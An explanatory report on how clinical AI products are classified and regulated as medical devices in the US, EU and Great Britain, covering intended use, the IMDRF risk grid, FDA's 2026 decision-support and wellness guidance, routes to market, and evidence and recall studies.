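# How regulatory category assignment shapes oversight of AI systems in healthcare

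## What a regulatory category is and how a clinical AI product gets one

The regulatory category of a clinical AI product is its legal status under medical device law. A product may fall outside that law, or it may be a medical device of a given risk class. Clinical AI includes software that reads scans, warns of sepsis, writes up consultations or answers a patient's questions about a rash. The makers' obligations depend heavily on the category. Some must gather clinical evidence and satisfy an outside reviewer before they can sell their product, while others can start selling immediately. The category also affects who is liable for harm to a patient and whether an insurer pays.

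A clinical AI product's regulatory category results from two decisions. Qualification determines whether the product is a medical device. If it is, classification determines its risk class.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, while the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and decides what it covers. In the European Union, national authorities police the market, and independent organisations called notified bodies certify devices above the lowest class. In Great Britain, the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and approved bodies do the same job as the EU's notified bodies.

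### Qualification, then classification

A product qualifies as a medical device if it meets the legal definition of one. The American statutory definition, reproduced in FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, includes articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or for curing, easing, treating or preventing it. The European and British definitions are similar but explicitly include software, while the American one mentions software only to exclude some functions.

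The important word in all three is "intended". Plenty of hospital software has no medical purpose, even when the hospital depends on it. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of the EU's member states, writes the guidance that software makers in Europe generally start from. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) places software for invoicing, staff planning and e-mail outside device law.

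MDCG states explicitly that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for qualification. A staff-planning program could hurt people by leaving an intensive care ward short of nurses, but it would still not be a medical device.

A medical device's class depends partly on the risk it poses. The United States has three classes, I to III, and according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, risk to the patient or user is a major factor in choosing among them. The EU and Great Britain each have four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), but their classification rules differ, so the same program can be in one class in the EU and another in Great Britain.

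### Why both decisions start from intended use

Intended use is what the maker presents the product as being for. EU and British law use the term "intended purpose", which means much the same. In Britain, the evidence for it is the labelling, the instructions and the promotional material. EU law adds sales statements and the maker's own clinical evaluation. The American definition is broader. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, and notes that the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution, as well as words, may show that intent.

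"Objective" means that a company's private intentions for its product do not matter. The same is true in Britain, where under MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), what counts is how an objective observer would read the maker's materials.

MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives two examples that show how a maker's marketing claims can determine whether a product is a medical device. Both products are ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, and both only produce a summary for the doctor to check. One maker sells its scribe as help with paperwork, and that scribe is not a medical device. The other maker advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", which makes it a device. A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis"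 would not change that, because MHRA does not accept one when medical claims appear elsewhere in the sales material.

There are decent reasons to use marketing copy to decide a safety question. One is that the same technology can have different uses. FDA gives the example of a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt to their own products) that could underlie both a tool for identifying tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot for discussing the pathology report. A category attached to the model would have to cover both products, which can go wrong in quite different ways.

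The other reason is that a stated purpose gives reviewers something to test. MHRA gives the fictional example of an eye-screening program whose maker describes it as monitoring disease in "patients with diabetes" and alerting users when to refer them, though the maker trained it only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. MHRA's improved statement specifies that trained optometrists use the program to detect stage 1 diabetic retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. It also lists the compatible scanners and commits the maker to at least 97% sensitivity (the share of true cases the software catches) and 88% specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). A trial can confirm or refute those figures, but it is hard to see how one could test the original statement.

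Broader claims require more evidence. If a maker does not say which patients the product is for, MHRA assumes the largest possible population and expects evidence for all of it. A modest claim requires less, and a modest enough one takes the product out of device law. This approach is weak when the software does something beyond the modest claim, which can happen unintentionally with generative AI. FDA points out that a tool for summarising a consultation might hallucinate, that is, produce false content, and so suggest a diagnosis that nobody had raised.

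### Who decides

The company that makes a product is the first to decide its regulatory category, using a procedure that FDA provides. The company defines the product's intended use, compares it with the statutory definition of a medical device, then searches the agency's databases for a similar product to see which class it is in. A company that is still unsure can e-mail the agency, or file a 513(g) request, named after the section of the statute, for a formal determination.

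In the EU and Great Britain, the maker likewise writes the purpose statement and applies the classification rules. If the product is class IIa or above, the maker must submit the file to a notified or approved body, which checks the evidence against the stated purpose. In an MHRA case study, a maker and its approved body agree on the risk category of a program that helps family doctors spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. But the reviewers find that the scans came from a single specialist centre, more than 80% of the patients were women, and no family doctor had tried the software. The maker has to run a new clinical investigation and narrow the age range, and the product reaches the market two years late.

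Scrutiny before sale falls mainly on makers who have placed their products in the higher classes. A maker who concludes that its software is not a device, or is only class I, can usually launch it without outside review. The same is broadly true in the United States, where FDA exempts most class I devices and some class II devices from review before marketing. So when a maker wrongly places a product at the bottom of the scale, the mistake tends to come out late, when a regulator investigates a product already on sale or someone goes to court.

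Courts make the final decision on what the law means. Regulators publish a lot of guidance, and companies follow it closely, but it does not bind judges. The MDCG notes in its own guidance that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of EU law.

A product's category can change. Makers often add features to software, and a new feature can give the product a new purpose. The MHRA expects makers to reassess whether device law applies each time they change the product.

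### The international risk grid

Device classification developed around hardware, and regulators worried about devices that send energy into the body, enter it or sit close to sensitive organs. A program on a phone does none of these things. If it injures someone, it does so by supplying wrong information that somebody acts on. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published a method for ranking that kind of risk.

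IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. It assigns the software a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how much the software's information matters to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Both factors are taken from the maker's statement of intended use. IMDRF's categories are separate from any legal category.

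| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software belongs under "treat or diagnose" if someone will use its output for immediate or near-term action, either to deliver therapy or to detect a disease. It belongs under "drive" if the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by aiding a diagnosis, triaging patients or detecting early signs of disease. It belongs under "inform" if the output prompts no near-term action, such as a list of options or a collection of relevant clinical data.

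A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious when accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions such as biopsies, or when timely treatment prevents irreversible harm, but action is not normally time-critical. It is non-serious when it progresses slowly and predictably and minor treatment is enough to manage it.

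Two skin-lesion programs among IMDRF's examples show the difference between columns. The category IV program maps a lesion's structure and identifies it as malignant or benign. The category III program takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses to make the diagnosis. Both address the same disease, but the diagnosis depends more on the software in the first case.

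Under the IMDRF framework, software intended for several conditions takes the highest category that any of them would give it. If lay people will use the software for a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical. The software's transparency does not affect its category, though IMDRF considers transparency important for safety in other ways.

The boundaries between cells are less clear than the table suggests. IMDRF puts a program that scores people's risk of stroke or heart disease in category II, citing the criterion for software that informs clinical management in a critical condition. But its explanation describes detecting early signs of a condition that is not normally time-critical, which IMDRF's own definitions treat as driving clinical management in a serious condition. Both cells happen to be category II, so the inconsistency doesn't affect this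 program's category, but for most products moving one column would change it.

The grid is a shared reference, and each regulator chooses whether and how to adopt it. IMDRF stated in 2014 that it was not a regulatory classification. According to members' own accounts as of 1 September, collected in IMDRF (2026), the EU has implemented the framework, and the United States and the United Kingdom have partly implemented it. Partial implementation can mean leaving out some elements or applying the framework to fewer products. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid without replacing it.

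Even the EU's main classification rule for software (Rule 11), which was written to mirror the grid, does not match it exactly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the rule to bring the two closer. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, called it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

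### One product in three versions

Suppose a company sells three versions of an application, all built on the same large language model. Version A summarises a consultation. Version B lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, with sources. Version C tells a patient whether to go to hospital. IMDRF regards otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ, so each version has to be categorised separately.

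Version A is not on the grid because the grid covers software with a medical purpose, and a record of a conversation does not have one. The doctor checks the summary and files it, and the company claims only that this saves paperwork. If the company began to advertise better diagnoses, the grid would apply, and Version A would most plausibly fall under "inform", which includes software that aggregates clinical information. That would make it category I, or category II for critical conditions.

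Version B is harder to place. Its row is clear, because the company sells it for all kinds of patients, some of them critically ill, and the highest category applies. Its column is debatable. Telling a doctor about the options for diagnosis counts as informing, which gives category II, while analysing a patient's information to aid a definitive diagnosis counts as driving, which gives category III. The official examples support both readings. MDCG treats a program that ranks chemotherapy options for certain cancer patients as merely informing. IMDRF puts software that analyses several test results and recommends diagnoses under "drive", and this is the closer match because it concerns diagnosis. Category III is therefore the cautious choice, though the company would argue for category II. The sources that Version B supplies don't affect its place on the grid, but they matter much more in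 American law, where one part of a four-part test is whether the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

Version C involves no doctor. A patient at home types in symptoms and gets advice on whether to go to hospital. This is triage, so it falls under "drive". The condition counts as critical on two separate grounds, since some users will be having heart attacks and all of them are lay people without professional support. Version C is therefore category III. If it also told patients which disease they had, there would be a strong case for placing it in the "treat or diagnose" column and category IV.

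## When software counts as a medical device in the United States

The American definition of a medical device covers most software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the federal device statute. That section excludes five kinds of software function, and makers who want to stay outside device law usually try to fit their products into one of them.

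The statute, published on govinfo, excludes software for administrative support, such as billing and appointment scheduling. It also excludes electronic patient records, software that stores or displays test results without interpreting them, and software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to disease. The exclusion for patient records applies only if health professionals created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, the records are part of certified health IT, and the maker does not intend the software to analyse them for diagnosis or treatment.

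The remaining exclusion covers some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. Most of the debate about section 520(o) concerns this exclusion.

All five exclusions apply to individual functions, and one product can have several functions. If a hospital application both schedules appointments and reads X-rays, FDA can regulate the X-ray function as a device but cannot regulate the scheduling function. It may still examine how the scheduling affects the safety of the X-ray function.

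### The four criteria for clinical decision support

Decision support falls outside device law only if it meets four criteria. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system" such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
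3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

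Under Criterion 1, AI that reads scans, pathology slides or heart traces remains subject to device law, however clearly it shows the basis for its output. Numerical data are harder to classify. FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between them. A program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be outside device law. A program that reads hourly pulse and blood-oxygen measurements for signs of deterioration is a device, and so is one that analyses only five consecutive intervals between heartbeats.

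Criterion 2 covers information from patient records and medical literature, such as symptoms, laboratory results, discharge summaries, guidelines and published studies. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software may use the report, though it may not analyze the scan itself. FDA also expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the information's relevance to patient care. A program that predicts heart disease partly from genetic variants with no established relevance doesn't qualify.

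Criterion 3 concerns who receives the software's output and how much that person is left to decide. FDA's definition of a health care professional includes anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, such as nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers. The software may give these professionals a list of options, ranked or unranked. FDA does not regard "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" as a recommendation.

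Patient-facing software fails criterion 3 because that criterion covers only recommendations to a health care professional. FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, and gives as one example a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. The statute doesn't explain the distinction, but one reason may be that the exclusion relies on a clinician to check the software's advice (criterion 4), which most patients could not do for themselves. According to the law firm Covington, early drafts of FDA's guidance proposed enforcement discretion (an announced choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply) for some consumer-facing decision support, but neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version included it.

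FDA recommends that makers seeking to meet criterion 4 identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the doctor what is missing or uncertain for the particular patient. Makers may use other methods that allow independent review.

In one of FDA's examples, software counts as a device even though its maker discloses a good deal about it. The software reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published summary performance figures. But the doctor can't see which parts of the record the software considered or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The doctor also can't tell whether the maker tested it on data separate from the training data, or how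 closely the cases resembled the doctor's own patients.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA published draft guidance on decision support in 2017 and 2019 and its first final guidance in September 2022. Akin Gump noted in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) that the final version narrowed the exclusion considerably compared with the 2019 draft. The trade reporter McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 document "set a dismal record for pushback".

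The most important change in 2026 concerns software that gives one answer. In 2022, FDA treated software as a device if it offered "a single, specific, selected output or solution" or a risk score. According to Covington, this was difficult in practice because developers seemed to need a list of options for every case, even when good practice allowed only one.

FDA still holds that software giving a single specific output fails criterion 3. But it now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras confirmed that the policy can cover a single risk score.

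The guidance pairs examples that benefit from this policy with slightly altered versions that FDA would still regulate. Some of the pairs are below, with the reasons FDA gave at the town hall.

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA would regulate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Too little time for review |
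| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time for review |
| Drafts a report summary, with a suggested diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | Analyses an image |

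The radiology example matters to companies selling documentation software, many of which now use generative AI. The program summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for the radiologist to review, revise and finalise. Covington reads the example as a sign that FDA is open to such tools, but finds the agency's position on the full range of documentation software unclear.

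FDA has not explained how a maker should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate, as both Covington and the National Law Review noted. Clinicians can disagree about this. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic in a case where two infectious disease specialists would disagree about which to use.

FDA also changed its reasoning on urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed criterion 3. It now applies criterion 4 instead, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The change has little practical effect, since an alarm for sepsis or stroke, for example, is a device under either reasoning. The text issued on 6 January still contained the older reasoning in places, and the version reissued on 29 January deleted a leftover reference to it.

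No fixed number of hours makes a decision time-critical. The table's 24-hour prediction fails, but Deoras said at the town hall that other predictions of harm within 24 hours would not necessarily fail. He added that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

The discussion of automation bias also moved to criterion 4. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a computer, either by following its bad advice or by failing to act when it gives no prompt. FDA believes urgency makes it worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's analysis, objects that FDA supports this with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, before smartphones were widespread. One paper is weak evidence for a rule that keeps a whole group of products under regulation, but its age doesn't show that the effect is absent in hospitals.

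Other edits make the exclusion somewhat easier to use. FDA no longer limits patient information to what doctors normally discuss in clinical conversations. It also wants makers to avoid information overload and describe their methods "at a level of detail appropriate for the intended user". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcome this in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, because the 2022 disclosures had seemed almost impossible for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to provide.

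### What the law excludes and what FDA declines to enforce

A program that lists treatment options and meets all four criteria is not a device. Software that gives a single recommendation under the 2026 policy is still a device, but FDA has announced that it does not intend to apply the rules to it. The difference is easy to miss because companies can sell both kinds of software today without FDA review. Cooley's description of single-recommendation software as something that "can be considered non-device CDS" differs from what FDA wrote.

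The difference would matter if FDA later took a stricter view, because it could end its enforcement discretion by publishing new guidance. The current guidance does not bind the agency or give anyone rights, so a company could not insist that FDA keep to it. Gonzalez and Newberger suggest that this flexibility is one effect of FDA's decision to use discretion instead of broadening its reading of criterion 3.

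FDA cannot cancel a statutory exclusion in that way. To bring excluded decision support back under device law, the health secretary must find that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Under the text on govinfo, the secretary must publish the finding and its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment, and then issue a final order identifying the software function. The secretary can use the same procedure for patient records and software that displays test results, but not for administrative or lifestyle software, so removing those last two exclusions would take an act of Congress.

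The exclusions also do not cover software that meets the statutory criteria for class III, the highest risk class. Congress ordered the health department to report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

FDA could still adopt a narrower reading of the four criteria later, as it did in 2022. But a company could then argue in court that its software meets the statutory criteria and was never a device. A company relying on enforcement discretion for a single-output program would have a harder case, because it would first have to show that FDA has misread criterion 3.

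### General wellness products

On 6 January FDA also revised its policy on general wellness products, which are low-risk products meant for healthy living and not for diagnosing or treating disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statute excludes wellness software from the definition of a device, while other wellness products depend on FDA's enforcement discretion. A sleep-tracking app can therefore have firmer legal protection than a wristband sold for the same purpose.

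FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers products that are low risk and that their makers intend only for wellness. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that needs specific safety controls, such as a laser. The maker may make claims about sleep, weight, stress or fitness. It may also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that lifestyle affects it, but only in cautious terms: the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it.

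The new part concerns products that use non-invasive sensors to estimate bodily values such as blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation. FDA may treat these as wellness products on six conditions:

- The product is non-invasive and is not an implant.
- It uses no technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
- The maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
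- The maker does not intend it to replace a device that FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- It does not show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

FDA gives a wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse as an example of a product that can meet these conditions. The agency had taken the opposite position in an earlier warning letter to the wearable company WHOOP, calling blood pressure readings inherently associated with diagnosis. A wearable that estimates glucose through microneedles does not qualify, even if the maker warns diabetics not to use it, because the needles pierce the skin.

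Manufacturers can validate a product using only their own tests, which FDA does not intend to check before sale. FDA also states that coverage by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

The product may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside a range suitable for wellness use. It cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or use a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger find these limits hard to reconcile with permission to show validated clinical values, and they point out that nobody has defined a "wellness" range for blood pressure. They also expect a wristband prompt to see a doctor to confuse users if it doesn't explain why. This restriction is odd for a safety rule, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure would benefit from the explanation.

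### Versions A, B and C under American law

The three versions of the imaginary application come out differently under section 520(o).

Version A, which summarises consultations, is probably not a device. According to Covington, FDA has previously signalled that software for clinical documentation counts as administrative support. Some doubt remains, because the statute's list of administrative functions does not mention clinical notes.

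New features could change the answer for Version A. If it began suggesting a diagnosis, the company would have to apply the four criteria to that function, though judging by the radiology example, the FDA might exercise enforcement discretion. A feature that listened for signs of depression in the patient's voice would raise a more serious problem. At the FDA town hall, Deoras said that software analysing voice characteristics to make recommendations about mental health would likely fail the first two criteria, even if a published clinical study had validated the recommendations.

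Version B lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, with sources. It can meet criterion 1 if it works from written symptoms, history and laboratory results, but not if the doctor can upload a scan for it to interpret. Guidelines and peer-reviewed studies would satisfy criterion 2 as sources, but unverifiable web pages would not. A list of diagnoses satisfies criterion 3. If the software sometimes gives only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, it almost exactly matches one of FDA's examples of enforcement discretion.

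Criterion 4 is the main obstacle for Version B. Citations help, but FDA also expects the company to describe the data, the validation studies and the gaps in the individual patient's information. The company sells the product for all kinds of patients, and its use in emergencies could make it a device. A careful company would limit the intended use to decisions that allow time for review. With that limit and adequate disclosure, the company would have a good argument that Version B is outside device law.

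Version C tells a patient whether to go to hospital. It fails criterion 3 because the user is not a health professional, and it would probably fail criterion 4 too, since some users need to decide immediately. The wellness exclusion does not apply, because deciding whether symptoms need hospital care is plainly related to disease. FDA has a separate policy of enforcement discretion for some symptom checkers, but Covington regards the boundary between those and regulated patient decision support as an open question.

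The cautious choice for both Version B and Version C on the IMDRF grid was category III. American law can exclude B from device regulation while C remains a device. This legal status depends less on how sick the patient is than on whether a professional receives the advice and has the time and information to check it.

### Objections to FDA's reading

Many critics of the 2022 guidance argued that FDA had gone beyond the statute. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) found that the new interpretation included "parameters not specifically delineated by the statute". An industry group petitioned FDA to withdraw the guidance, and Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate's health committee when the 2026 version appeared, also criticized it. The statutory text gives the critics some support, because it does not require a list of options or mention urgent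 decisions.

FDA's reading has a textual basis too. Covington thinks the agency gave weight to the plural "recommendations", though that seems a weak justification for regulating a program because it offers one good answer instead of three. The argument about urgency is better, at least since FDA moved it to criterion 4, because a doctor with no time to review the basis for a recommendation cannot review it independently. In the 2026 guidance, FDA gives companies much of what they wanted on single outputs without conceding that its earlier reading was wrong.

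FDA issued the January guidance without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They also question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since poorly validated risk scores and diagnoses can harm patients. FDA says anyone may comment on any guidance at any time, but it may not act on the comments until it next revises the document. Consultation beforehand would have given doctors and patient groups a chance to challenge the examples before companies began relying on them, though it doesn't guarantee a popular result, since the 2022 guidance was unpopular even after two drafts.

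Criterion 4 faces a more basic objection when applied to language models. A model can produce a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, so a doctor who reads the explanation may not be checking the real basis. Commissioner Marty Makary promoted the January guidance as a way to encourage innovation in AI, but it mentions AI only in a list of methods that a maker might describe. When asked about language models at the town hall, Deoras said they may meet the criterion if they sufficiently enable independent review, which largely restates the rule.

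One reply is that the doctor needs to check the recommendation, not the computation. If Version B cites a guideline, the doctor can compare that guideline with the patient's record without knowing how the model found it. This works reasonably well for the diagnoses on the list but less well for one the model has left out, since there is no citation to prompt the doctor to think of it.

Doctors also differ in how well they can check the software's recommendations. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) observed that decision support is useful partly because it brings the best specialists' knowledge to other doctors, who are likely to rely on it more than the specialists would. The statute addresses this only indirectly, because criterion 4 depends on whether the maker intends doctors to rely primarily on the software. Evidence that doctors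 do so in practice would not settle whether a product meets the criterion. FDA may ask for usability tests if it doubts that doctors can review a product's recommendations, but Deoras said the agency has no specific advice on what those tests should show.

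## United States risk classes and the evidence each one requires

Version C of the imaginary application, which tells patients whether to go to hospital, is a medical device in the United States, so the company has to find its risk class. FDA's regulations list about 1,700 types of device and assign each one a class. A new product takes the class of the type it matches, so FDA does not normally assess each product's risk separately.

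The class determines which legal controls apply. Makers of devices in all three classes must follow general controls unless FDA exempts them. These controls require makers to register with the agency, list their devices, run a quality system, and report injuries, malfunctions and corrections. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which FDA writes for each device type. FDA has suggested that special controls for generative AI devices could include monitoring their performance after sale. Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, for which FDA thinks general and special controls are not enough. Makers of these devices need premarket approval.

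### The three routes to market

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use, then compares their technology. The technology can differ as long as the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

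For AI software, the file usually describes the algorithm, the software testing and a performance study. In a typical study, the maker runs the software on stored scans that experts have labelled. Makers of software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist often add a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. Lee, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing, in which researchers plan a study and then follow patients through it.

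The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. By law, a new type of device starts in class III regardless of its risk, and a De Novo request asks FDA to move it to class I or II. The maker identifies the risks, proposes controls for them, and submits evidence about the device itself rather than a comparison with a predicate. FDA then decides whether that evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Makers of diagnostic AI usually include a clinical study.

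Premarket approval is for class III devices. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate, usually through clinical trials, and FDA normally inspects the factory. Few AI products have taken this route. Premarket approval also affects whether injured patients can sue under state law.

### How one De Novo decision sets the category for later products

When FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type with its own special controls. Companies that later develop a similar product can use the first device as a predicate to seek 510(k) clearance, but their product has to meet the same special controls.

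In April 2018, FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist's interpretation. The maker had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. FDA created a class II device type for retinal diagnostic software, with special controls that require clinical performance data, user training and tests of whether people can operate the device properly. When a second company, Eyenuk, sought clearance for its retinal software in 2020, it cited IDx-DR as the predicate and had also run a prospective trial.

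In another De Novo decision, two months before IDx-DR's, FDA accepted less demanding evidence. Viz.ai's program ContaCT checks CT scans for blocked brain arteries and alerts a stroke specialist. Its main accuracy study used 300 stored scans. FDA created a class II device type for software that triages scans, and other companies soon used it for other conditions. Aidoc, for example, cited ContaCT as the predicate for a program that flags bleeding in the brain, and tested that program on stored scans.

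Both types are class II, so a hospital can't tell from the class alone how thoroughly a maker tested its product. The special controls are more informative, and anyone can look them up in the regulation for the device type.

FDA can also move an entire device type to another class. In January 2020 it moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms from class III to class II, having concluded that special controls could manage the risk. Later products of that type could use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval.

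The 2026 paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that 510(k) clearance lets gaps in evidence spread through chains of predicates, and that many of those predicates lack rigorous clinical validation. Special controls limit this problem because every later product has to meet them. But if a study on stored scans is enough to meet the controls, the tenth product in the chain can reach hospitals with no better evidence than the first.

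According to FDA, a generative AI device could fail the 510(k) comparison with an older device even if both have the same intended use, because the technology is likely to raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The agency also expects devices with new intended uses to go through De Novo or premarket approval. Its examples of such uses include diagnosing conditions across broad areas of medicine and providing services to patients with little or no professional oversight.

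Version C fits the second example. Unless the company found a suitable predicate, it would probably file a De Novo request and propose special controls for software that advises patients at home. If FDA agreed, competitors would have to meet those controls too. The first company would therefore have some influence over the evidence its competitors need, but it would also have to pay for the first study.

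### Updates that FDA approves in advance

FDA clears or approves a particular version of a device. A maker that changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs to file a new submission. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain a model several times a year.

In December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to authorise some changes ahead of time through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

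- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks

Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on new scans and to add support for another manufacturer's scanner. Under the plan, the company can release a new version without going back to FDA only if that version passes the tests in the protocol. The company can't use the plan to turn its lung software into heart software, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

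To guard against gradual drift, Congress requires a competitor using the lung software as a predicate to compare its product with the version FDA originally cleared, without the changes made under the plan.

These plans work best for updates that a company can describe beforehand. A model that keeps learning while hospitals use it, which FDA calls "unlocked", is harder to test because its behaviour may change after the test. As of November 2024, FDA had not authorised any unlocked AI device.

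### What makers tested their devices on

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,357 AI devices, of which 78% are in radiology, 9% in cardiovascular medicine and 5% in neurology. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. In counts of earlier versions of FDA's list, about 97% took that route, most of the rest went through De Novo, and only a handful received premarket approval.

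According to the paper, only three devices were tested on patient outcomes, meaning whether patients did better. This standard is demanding because a program can read scans accurately without improving anyone's health, for instance if doctors would have found the same tumours anyway, and it takes a large study to find out whether patients benefit. Many ordinary diagnostic tests would also fail to meet it.

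*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public documents for 903 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). For the remaining 180, this information was missing.

Windecker and colleagues classed 193 of the 505 reported studies as retrospective, 41 as prospective and 12 as randomised, so only about one in twenty of all 903 devices had a reported prospective study. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter did so for age groups. A hospital with many elderly patients often could not tell from these documents whether the software works for them.

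The FDA sees more evidence than the public does, because the published summaries leave out much of what a manufacturer submits. Some devices with no reported study may therefore have had an adequate one, but hospitals and doctors can't rely on it unless the manufacturer shares it.

### Recalls and missing validation

The missing evidence would matter less if devices without clinical studies performed as well as devices with them. Recalls provide a rough check on whether they do. In device law, a recall can be a software correction as well as a withdrawal from the market.

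Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used FDA's summaries to classify each device as having no reported validation, retrospective validation or validation in a prospective trial. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109, and delays or loss of function caused another 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

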